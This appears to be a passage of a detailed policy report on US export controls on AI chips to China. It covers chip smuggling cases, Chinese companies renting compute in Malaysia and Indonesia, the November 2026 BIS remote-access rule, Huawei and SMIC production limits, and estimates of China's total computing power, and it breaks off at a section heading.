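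The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, American and Singaporean officials inspected the company, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. The Justice Department then took over the case as a criminal investigation. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police had found no offence but were still investigating.

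In November 2026 the technology news site The Information alleged that a network including Megaspeed had moved about 240,000 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, to China. Reuters couldn't verify this. If the allegation is right, the Megaspeed entry in Epoch AI's list is less than half what it should be.

Huang had dismissed such reports in 2025, saying there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" because Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems weigh nearly two tons, according to a letter from Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren (2026). In late 2026, one of these systems, with 72 chips equal to about 245 H100e, turned up in a Shanghai data centre. Its Taiwanese maker, Gigabyte, traced it to a Malaysian customer that had received it legally as a sample, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte said it had obtained the export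 permits and signed agreements against resale.

At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. He blamed a complicated supply chain and did not give a number. IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'* reports that Huang first suspected diversion "around 2025" and still didn't believe that Megaspeed had sent chips to China. Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed after Megaspeed refused to let it open certain boxes at a Malaysian site. Nvidia and its critics now agree that smuggling happens but disagree about how much there is and who is responsible.

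### Why renting seemed legal

A Chinese company that rents chips abroad sends its data to a foreign data centre, trains or runs a model there and brings back the results, without ever taking possession of the chips. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to take the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Fortune (2025).

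BIS had advised that selling computing power was a service outside its rules, because the seller doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. In October 2023 it banned exporters from sending advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it didn't say whether this covered a data centre with Chinese tenants. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited some of this business, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

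BIS now says that the 2023 rule already covered some rentals, and that an exporter needed a licence if a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Nvidia told its cloud partners to keep Chinese customers to 49% of their business, just under that level. Companies that relied on the older advice have a reasonable complaint. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority to regulate rentals at all, since BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act.

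### Johor's data centres and their tenants

Most of the rented chips are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data on large data centres, finds that three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the tracked overseas compute with likely Chinese tenants. DayOne runs two of them and Bridge Data Centres the third. Most of the rest is at a site run by the American company Oracle on the Indonesian island of Batam. Together, the sites in Johor and Batam added computing power equivalent to about 700,000 H100 chips between January and October 2026.

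The main customers are large Chinese internet companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from one company that runs a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks that company is ByteDance. Tencent had reportedly arranged to rent 100,000 chips from Oracle for five years, but Oracle cancelled the deal in early November after American officials raised concerns. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied for licences to put 1.12 million H200s of their own in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without a decision.

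ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, a somewhat smaller share than the Institute for Progress estimates. It puts their share of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models higher, at about a third, or 1.2 million H100e. Training such a model requires thousands of chips working together, and the foreign data centres have much bigger clusters than most Chinese ones. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative.

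### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS issued its rule on remote access on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if they know that it gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The threshold works out as

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

The threshold is much easier to reach with newer chips. National Law Review (2026) calculates that 223 of Nvidia's B300s, or four racks of 72, would exceed it. This is low enough to affect many data centres that only run finished models, as well as those that train them.

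The rule counts a company as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so it covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. It adds up the chips at data centres that share work, so a customer can't avoid the rule by splitting its rental among several sites. Suppliers must also find out who their customers' customers are, and if a data centre won't answer, BIS will normally presume that the supplier knew about a violation.

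Data centres already renting significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop. The demand is unusual because the chips left the United States or Taiwan long ago. BIS reasons that putting a chip to a forbidden use counts as a new transfer, even if nobody moves the chip.

To make smuggling harder, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Recipients with American parent companies are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries.

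One exemption covers recommender systems, which choose the videos, products or posts a user sees. A data centre can rent any number of chips to a Chinese company without a licence if the company uses them only to rank, filter or suggest, not to generate new content. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. American officials say they don't want to block ordinary business, but ByteDance and Alibaba, which run recommender systems, also build advanced AI models.

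The rule also covers a third route, in which a Chinese company designs a chip and has a foreign foundry make it. Under a January 2025 system, foundries and packaging companies could in some cases self-certify that a Chinese customer's chip didn't need a licence. The new rule closes this route by tying permission to the designer's status. According to ChinaTalk, the Financial Times reported that TSMC and Samsung had begun pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and Xiaomi. The rule also affects designers in some friendly countries. Holland & Knight note that Israeli companies can't get "authorised" status and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

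The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because a chip installed there has never left the country. A Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia that it can't rent in Johor. ChinaTalk expects BIS to deal with this.

### How long the rule could delay China

ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect in months of delay. If the rule makes China reach a given level of compute in June instead of March, the delay is three months. ChinaTalk's model counts clusters of more than 2,000 chips, in China and abroad. For every ten percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops, the delay by the end of 2028 grows by slightly more than a month.

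The share the rule actually stops accounts for about half the spread in ChinaTalk's results. Roughly,

share stopped = share covered × share refused a licence × share that doesn't leak.

Suppose the rule covers 95% of rented compute, BIS refuses licences for 80% of that, and customers still obtain 25% of the refused compute through intermediaries. The rule then stops 57% of rented compute and causes a delay of about six months. If a generous reading of the recommender exemption cuts coverage to 60%, BIS refuses 70% and 40% of the refused compute leaks, the rule stops only 25% and the delay is about three months. These inputs are invented, but they illustrate how ordinary compromises in enforcement could halve the delay.

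The delay also depends on how much Chinese companies would otherwise have rented. Before the rule, the research firm SemiAnalysis expected their overseas leasing to double by 2029. Chinese developers can also partly make up for a delay in compute by other means, including distillation, so their AI models would be delayed by less.

### Enforcement and chip tracking

ChinaTalk estimates that the rule, as written, covers nearly all the visible rented compute used for advanced models. Most doubts are about how BIS will apply it. BIS will judge licence applications case by case and has published no criteria. It also decides what counts as a recommender system, and the export-control analyst Chris McGuire warned that a broad reading could create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". Political support is uncertain too. In November President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang,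 who had resigned during the Megaspeed controversy. Senator Maria Cantwell had already accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

BIS also has few people to check who is using the chips. In 2025 it had eight export-control officers abroad, one of them in Southeast Asia. Mint reports that the total should reach 20 by the end of 2026 and could reach 65 a year later if Congress provides the money. Malaysia's government has told data-centre operators to follow the American rule but doesn't require them to disclose their users. Industry figures in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

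Some companies have already reacted. A day after the rule took effect, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai data-centre company that reportedly supplies Alibaba, gave up its deposit on a $49 million land purchase. Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company whose major Chinese customer is ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its customers by mid-2027. If others do the same, the rule will move computing power from Chinese to American developers. But people in the industry expect some small operators with only Chinese customers to smuggle their chips into China instead, where Washington could no longer cut off access to them.

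Location tracking, which the Chip Security Act would require, could make smuggling harder. One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message from a computer in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can therefore be at most 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. If the computer is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Shanghai. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, or another machine could reply in its place. A smuggler could disconnect the chip, but the missing replies would give investigators a reason to visit.

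Nvidia now requires foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips to prove where the chips are with its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. The software could have revealed that the Shanghai rack had left Malaysia, but it can't show whether ByteDance is using a chip in Johor. Enforcing the rental rule therefore still depends on data centre operators telling the truth about their customers.

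## China's own chip production and whether controls speed it up

If smuggling and renting become harder, Chinese companies will have to rely more on chips made in China. China's output is small but growing fast. In the American debate, Nvidia's management argues that the controls have given Huawei a market, while supporters of controls point to how little computing power Huawei can produce.

### State money and state orders

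Beijing was funding a domestic chip industry long before the export controls of October 2022. In 2014 it set up a national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, with about 139 billion yuan. It added about 204 billion yuan in 2019 and 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, called for Chinese suppliers to provide 70% of core components and materials within ten years. China fell far short of that target in chips.

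Some of the companies can now pay for their own growth. CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM memory, raised 57.9 billion yuan when it listed its shares in July 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that CXMT's net profit for the first nine months of the year was 132 billion yuan, almost as much as the Big Fund's whole first round. High global memory prices produced much of that profit, so Chinese memory capacity would probably be expanding quickly even without export controls.

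The government also influences what Chinese companies buy. In August 2026 Nvidia told US regulators that China had restricted sales of some H200 products, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Beijing wants Chinese suppliers to provide 70% of the silicon wafers used in the country this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. In June Bloomberg Intelligence surveyed 60 Chinese technology executives. Their companies spent 30% of their AI chip budgets on local chips and planned to spend 46% over the next 12 months.

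### SMIC's factories

SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces 7 nm-class processors, so Huawei and its smaller Chinese rivals depend on it. In the second quarter of 2026, SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity, up from 68.1% in early 2023, and its revenue rose 36% from a year earlier to $3.01 billion. It couldn't meet demand and raised its prices. But its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said most of the surge came from supporting chips, such as those that manage power or connect optical cables, which makes SMIC's record results weaker evidence of a boom in Chinese AI processors.

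SMIC's newest process in mass production, N+3, has caused some confusion about how far the company has come. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined a Huawei phone processor made with it and found that the finest wires were 32.5 nm apart, compared with 36 nm in an Intel laptop chip made with 18A. Cnews.cz's *Čínská čipová technologie sílí* explains that SMIC probably exposes those layers at least four times, which takes up a lot of machine time. But the transistors beneath the wires are only slightly denser than in TSMC's 6 nm process, so although N+3 is a real achievement without EUV, it doesn't put SMIC level with Intel.

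SMIC's next process, N+4, should increase density by only about 20%. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to remain about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

### CXMT and high-bandwidth memory

CXMT is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, but as of late November 2026 no Chinese company was making HBM in volume. CXMT has sent several Chinese chip designers samples of HBM3E, which accounted for most HBM revenue worldwide in the second quarter. According to Reuters sources in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, only 20–30% of the HBM3E that CXMT makes is usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One source said CXMT's memory performed more like HBM3, the previous generation.

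CXMT nevertheless planned to begin limited HBM production by the end of the year. A company in a competitive market would probably wait until it could produce more cheaply, but Chinese chip designers have few alternatives. HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the usual price, and Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers have raised their AI chip prices by 20–50%.

People familiar with CXMT put it three to five years behind the leading memory makers. It is building a factory in Shanghai with HBM lines, due to reach volume production in 2027, and a separate plant to stack and package the memory. These investments could greatly increase output, but more wafers won't help much unless yield also improves.

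### Chinese lithography machines

China has started to make its own immersion DUV scanners, the kind SMIC uses for its best chips. The manufacturer is Shanghai Aishengna, which two state-owned shareholders founded in 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan. It planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. ASML makes about 130 a year, according to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

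The Chinese lithography machines need more testing and are well behind ASML's, but they could serve as a fallback if Western governments stop ASML from selling or servicing scanners in China. *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026) reports that Huawei has backed important lithography suppliers and put them in touch with SMIC and other chipmakers.

The effort to build an EUV machine is more ambitious. In early 2025 a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers completed a prototype, according to a Reuters investigation that Jacobs recounts in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but at the time of the report it had not made a working chip. Its builders used parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand, and Chinese mirrors were still less accurate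 than those ASML gets from Zeiss.

The government aims to make working chips with the prototype by 2028, while people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Neither date is for mass production, which requires machines that run almost without interruption and a supply of new parts to build more of them. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines to make a difference until after 2030.

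The last stage could be slow, as it was for Western light sources. In October 2026 the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex exhibited a separate EUV light source with a stated output of just over 15 watts, and it reportedly needs another three to five years to commercialise it. The light sources in ASML's early machines delivered up to 11 watts in 2012, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, and TSMC didn't use EUV in mass production until 2019. Langdao probably measured its output before the losses in the optics, so its source may be further behind than it appears from these figures. But Chinese engineers know the method works and can study ASML's machines, so they may need less than the seven years between those dates.

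### Huawei against Nvidia in 2026

Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei takes all these constraints into account and estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips. Huawei's chips would have the computing power of 0.88 million Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia's would have that of 23 million, about 26 times as much.

Nvidia makes 5.9 ÷ 1.5, or about four times, as many chips. Its average chip is worth 3.9 H100e and Huawei's 0.59, a ratio of about 6.6. Multiplying the two gives the total:

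3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26.

Even if Huawei made as many chips as Nvidia, it would produce less than a sixth as much computing power. If Huawei doubled both its current output and the speed of its chips while Nvidia's stayed the same, Nvidia would still produce more than six times as much computing power.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar result in *China's AI Chip Deficit* in December 2025. He considered one million Huawei chips in 2026 a reasonable estimate and two million a very aggressive one. Even two million would give Huawei only about 4% of Nvidia's computing power. But his aggressive estimate for 2025 was 800,000 chips, which is how many Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made. Huawei has produced more chips than many supporters of controls expected, though not enough to change the comparison with Nvidia much.

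Huawei also still relies heavily on foreign parts. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 breaks down as follows.

| Chip | Units | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese, probably not true HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips are older 910Cs, which use foreign memory. They provide roughly two-fifths of the computing power because the 910C is about one and a half times as fast as the 950, Huawei's newest chip. The 950 is slower partly because Huawei now depends more on SMIC. According to McGuire, TSMC illicitly, and perhaps unknowingly, made nearly three million dies for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024, enough for about 1.5 million 910Cs before any losses in assembly.

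The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. It assumes that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, supply the memory in 2026, but nobody has confirmed that XMC's HBM line is running, and CXMT's HBM3E was only approaching limited production in late October. Huawei designs its own HBM and won't say who makes it, so outsiders can't easily check that assumption.

### Memory is the first limit, chip performance the next

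SMIC has been able to make processor dies faster than Huawei could get memory for them. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could have up to 1.5 million dies made in 2025 but finish only 200,000–300,000 chips, because it lacked HBM. Epoch AI's much higher estimate for that year includes chips made with stockpiled memory. Chinese companies had bought about 13 million HBM stacks in the last months of 2024, before the US ban took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of that stockpile in 2026.

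SMIC's capacity is also limited. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider this a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than Chinese companies' ability to design chips. The limit matters most for chips that don't need HBM. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips are 950PRs, which Epoch AI thinks use memory similar to that in phones. This memory is slow, but the chips are adequate for reading a user's question, which depends mostly on arithmetic. They let Huawei avoid the HBM shortage, but it has to compete with other Chinese designers for the SMIC wafers needed to make them.

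To see how the limits change over time, Epoch AI considers only the chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM. The gap with Nvidia is then

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM.

In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so the total gap in computing power is nearly 200-fold. By 2028 CXMT's expansion cuts the memory gap to about 11-fold, but Nvidia's faster chips raise its advantage per gigabyte to about 9-fold, so the total gap is still about 100-fold. From then on, more memory alone would help Huawei less, because its processors would be much weaker than Nvidia's.

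The 100-fold figure is unfavorable to Huawei because it excludes smuggled HBM and every chip with ordinary memory. Epoch AI also considers more favorable assumptions. If Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, which would cost more than $40 billion, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output. If China greatly expanded its memory industry by 2030, Huawei might make 12–18 million H100e that year, or 12–18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

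Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read memory, which limits how quickly models running on them can write answers. By this measure, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM would be about 3% of Nvidia's in 2028 instead of 1%. Huawei's chips are therefore likely to be more useful to Chinese companies for running models than for training them.

### The new roadmap

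On 17 September 2026, after Epoch AI's study, Huawei said it would launch the Ascend 960DT, a chip it markets for training, in the first quarter of 2027. That is three quarters earlier than planned, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). Huawei says the 960 series will be twice as fast as the 950, which would make it roughly as fast as Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so it may lose its advantage over the best Chinese chip sooner than McGuire expected.

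An earlier launch doesn't necessarily mean more total computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make the 960 with the same SMIC process as the 950, so most of the extra speed would have to come from larger dies or more of them. If each chip uses twice as much silicon, SMIC can make only about half as many from the same number of good wafers. Huawei's rotating chairman, Wang Tao, did not explain how the company would increase production, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

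Demand is already well ahead of supply. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing a shortage of components. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models, half of Epoch AI's estimate of the 2026 supply. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train their models mostly on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

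### Larger systems and LogicFolding

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 chips, with a combined peak of about 4,100 H100e. Nvidia puts 72 chips in a rack, or about 245 H100e if they are B300s.

In Nvidia's rack, every chip can send data to the others at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't provide that for thousands of chips, so it connects them in layers, and data going to a distant chip has to share links that may be congested. Huawei's system works best when software keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips.

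"Mixture-of-experts" models suit this arrangement because they contain many smaller networks and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Huawei can spread those networks over many chips, so that each chip stores and runs less. The chips exchange frequent but very small messages, which makes the bandwidth of each link less important. Morgan Stanley's Charlie Chan thinks such improvements are narrowing the practical gap with Nvidia, but Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to tell by how much.

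Larger systems help Huawei use its chips better, but they don't increase its supply. All the Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate would fill only about 130 SuperPoDs. dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026) reports that in September Huawei announced a system of 4,096 Ascend 960s, down from the 15,488 it had planned, and that this led the analyst Rui Ma to question its plans for expansion.

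Huawei plans to stack layers of logic in its chips in the 2030s, a method it calls LogicFolding. Stacking would fit more transistors into the same area without finer printing, and shorten some of the wires between them. Huawei reports that its first folded phone processor, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre and uses 41% less power. The first folded Ascend is due in 2030.

Phone processors are small and run cool, so success with them proves little about AI chips. Suppose 70% of phone dies measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect density, about 35% of dies measuring 400 square millimetres, close to the size Huawei uses in the 950, would work. If Huawei stacked two of these larger dies without testing them first, both would work in about 12% of cases, compared with 49% for the phone dies. Testing each die before stacking would avoid much of this loss, but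 Huawei would still have to bond the layers accurately and remove heat from the lower one.

China can import most of the machines it needs for two-layer stacking, because US and allied controls cover few of them. The Dutch company Besi, which makes machines for bonding dies together, got about 45% of its sales from China in late 2025. But Nvidia can use stacking too. Its Feynman chips, expected in 2028, will reportedly stack layers made with TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process, two years before Huawei stacks much less dense ones. LogicFolding could keep Huawei from falling further behind in density, but it would give Huawei the lead only if Nvidia had setbacks.

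### How Chinese chips can have 90% of the market and a minority of the compute

TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that Chinese suppliers will win nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. By most estimates, though, American companies designed the chips behind most of China's computing power. Both claims can be true because the forecast covers one year's market, while the estimates cover all the computing power China has.

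TrendForce's figure covers one year's market, while China's total computing power includes chips bought in earlier years. Nvidia sold large numbers of chips legally in China before 2025, and many of them are still running. China could therefore switch almost entirely to new suppliers and still depend on its older chips for years.

Market figures probably also miss smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress estimates that these two sources provide 46% of China's AI computing power. Nearly all of those chips are American designs, so American designs would provide most of China's AI computing power if the older Nvidia chips in China supplied just a little over 4% of the total.

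Counting chips instead of computing power can also make a large difference. If a company buys nine Ascend 950s and one Nvidia B300, 90% of its new chips are Chinese, but they provide only 57% of its new computing power.

Bloomberg Intelligence's survey is harder to reconcile with TrendForce's estimate, because companies that spend 30% of their budgets on local chips can't be giving Chinese suppliers 90% of the same market. The 60 executives surveyed are a small sample, and they may have included spending on data centres abroad. Both figures suggest that Chinese buyers are turning to local chips, but TrendForce's 90% doesn't measure how much computing power China could keep if it lost access to American technology.

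### The case for selling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeated his case for sales in written remarks to Congress in December 2026, arguing that a complete ban would push China to build up its own industry and weaken American influence over the world's AI infrastructure. Some members of the Trump administration agree. McGuire says worries about Huawei becoming a serious competitor partly motivated the decision to allow H200 sales.

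The argument depends on what Huawei gains from each customer that Nvidia can't serve. The customer's money helps pay for Huawei's next chip and gives SMIC and CXMT a reason to expand. The customer's programmers also learn to use CANN, Huawei's software, and report bugs. As the software improves, the next customer has less reason to prefer Nvidia. Eventually Huawei could sell the same chips abroad, and it is already exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt.

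The controls are helping Chinese chipmakers in some ways. Cambricon's revenue more than doubled in the first half of 2026, and SMIC can raise prices because its customers can't go to TSMC. US controls also helped Huawei emerge as a major supplier, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *China’s Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*. The most lasting effect may be on software. A country short of HBM can buy more if the controls are loosened, but developers who have spent years adapting their programs to Huawei chips may not want to switch back.

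However, as Tang and Tran pointed out, Beijing's limits on chip imports weaken the case for selling to China. Beijing apparently sees a danger in the same dependence that Huang describes as an advantage for America.

### The case for withholding

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in January 2026 that selling chips to China would help the country's chip industry instead of holding it back. Both he and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have a commercial interest in whether the sales go ahead, since Nvidia would earn money from them and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

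Supporters of controls point out that China launched the Big Fund and Made in China 2025 years before the 2022 rules. The EUV project also predates those rules, but it may still be a response to earlier American restrictions. It is part of a six-year programme, and if the six years ended with the prototype in early 2025, the programme began around 2019. By then the US government was already pressing the Dutch government to stop ASML's first EUV sale to China and had put Huawei on its trade blacklist.

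*SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Communist Party's Global Times, cites industry observers who say China's move to domestic chips will continue whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. A Chinese state newspaper has an obvious motive to tell Americans that their controls are useless, but the claim also weakens the case for selling chips to China, because it implies that sales wouldn't stop the move to domestic chips.

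Their other main argument is that American chips would add to Chinese production. McGuire calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in a single year until at least 2028 or 2029. Even the 879,000 chips that BIS approved would have provided about as much computing power as Huawei's entire 2026 output.

The chip shortage in China supports this. While Huawei has a waiting list, a company that buys an H200 doesn't take a sale from Huawei, because someone else will buy the Ascend chip. H200 sales might reduce Huawei's prices and profits, but Beijing could replace the lost money.

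McGuire thought China was probably holding out for better chips when it refused to import the H20. That explanation is less convincing now, because Washington then offered much better chips and Beijing restricted those too. Beijing may have been bargaining for still more, but a desire to protect Huawei explains both decisions more simply.

### What would settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement comes from treating all export controls as one policy. A ban on Nvidia chips raises demand for Huawei's, while controls on lithography machines and HBM limit how much of that demand Huawei can meet. A government could allow chip sales and still withhold the machines. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that the equipment controls were crucial to keeping the American lead. Equipment controls also encourage Chinese toolmakers, as the orders for Aishengna's scanners suggest, but those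 companies are much further behind their foreign competitors than Huawei's chip designers are.

How much discouragement sales would have to cause can be put into numbers. Suppose the United States sold China three million H200s a year, worth about three million H100e. For China to end up with less new computing power in a given year, the sales would have to reduce Chinese production by more than that:

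share of output that sales must prevent = 3 million ÷ Chinese output without sales.

Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will produce about one million H100e with Chinese HBM in 2028. At that volume, the required reduction is 300%, which is impossible. At Epoch's optimistic figure of 12–18 million for 2030, a reduction of 17–25% would be enough. The case for selling is therefore stronger for later years, but only if Chinese production grows very fast. Someone who thinks the equipment controls will keep Huawei's production small has little reason to accept that case.

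A large, steady flow of H200s to China would provide the best evidence of whether sales replace Chinese production or add to it. If they replace it, Huawei should end up with unsold chips, SMIC and CXMT should delay new factories, and Chinese developers should do less work on Huawei's CANN software. If they add to it, Huawei's chips should remain scarce and the factories should open on schedule. Too few H200s have arrived for anyone to observe either result.

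Ordinary memory chips offer a rough comparison, because American rules don't stop Samsung from selling them in China. The Chinese company YMTC still had 38.5% of China's market for NAND, the memory used for storage, in the second quarter of 2026, ahead of Samsung's 33.5%. Access to good foreign products didn't prevent the rise of a strong Chinese competitor. However, buyers may have chosen YMTC partly because they feared future American restrictions, and NAND has no equivalent of CUDA to keep customers with a foreign supplier.

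Denying China Nvidia's chips has probably helped Huawei find customers and improve its software faster, but the limits on chipmaking machines and memory have kept Huawei from supplying a large amount of computing power. For the rest of this decade, selling advanced chips to China would very likely give it more computing power than withholding them. It is much less certain that sales would also leave China with a weaker chip industry in the 2030s. That may depend more on Beijing's own purchasing rules than on Washington's export licences.

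## How much computing power each side has

Estimates from late 2026 put China's computing power at between 4.6 million and about 6 million H100e, counting chips that Chinese companies bought, smuggled, made or rented abroad. Data centres in the United States have roughly seven times as much as those in China. Both figures are uncertain, because smugglers don't disclose their sales and cloud companies rarely name their customers. Many other published figures measure something else, such as one year's production.

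### Counting chips

In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the AI chips that Chinese companies get through different channels. The total was 2.8 million H100 equivalents, about 14% of the 20 million that Epoch AI attributed to the leading chip designers worldwide.

| Channel | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
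| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |

Legal purchases are the easiest to count, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. To estimate rentals, which are the hardest to count, ChinaTalk guessed a range for each foreign data centre known to serve Chinese companies and added an allowance for undiscovered sites. It also asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their computing power Chinese customers use, but none would say.

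ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million for the total. Its bounds are the sums of the low ends and the high ends of the four estimates, which would be right only if all four were wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the range would be roughly 2.2 to 4 million. But the ranges for smuggling and rentals are partly guesses, so the wider range may be safer.

### Counting workloads

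A day later, in a second article with the same title, ChinaTalk worked out how many chips China would need for everything it does with AI:

1. Running models for chatbots, businesses, video apps, surveillance and other uses would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Chips in service are busy only about 55% of the time, so China needs about 431,000.
2. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip works for about four months a year at 80% of capacity, or 2,336 hours, so China needs another 128,000.
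3. Together that makes about 558,000. ChinaTalk assumes that only 20% of China's chips are in service at any moment, while the rest are in reserve, in transit or not yet connected. Dividing by 0.2 gives 2.8 million.

About 300 million casual AI users need only 1,000 H100e in total, while business customers need about 50,000. The training figure starts from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. ChinaTalk raised that number by half because it suspects Chinese developers of understating their computing power.

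The agreement between the two articles is weak evidence that their totals are right, even though their results weren't compared until both were finished. The second total depends mostly on the 20% assumption. ChinaTalk considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which would give a total anywhere from 5.6 million (at 10%) to 1.9 million (at 30%). Nearly any result of the chip count would have fallen within that range.

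The 20% figure is also hard to reconcile with China's chip shortage. Companies that pay up to twice the normal price for smuggled chips are unlikely to leave four-fifths of their chips out of service. If half were in service, the same workloads would imply only 1.1 million H100e. It is more likely that ChinaTalk missed or underestimated some uses, which it admits is a risk of its method. It is least confident in its figure for surveillance, military and industrial systems.

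### Estimates from October and November 2026

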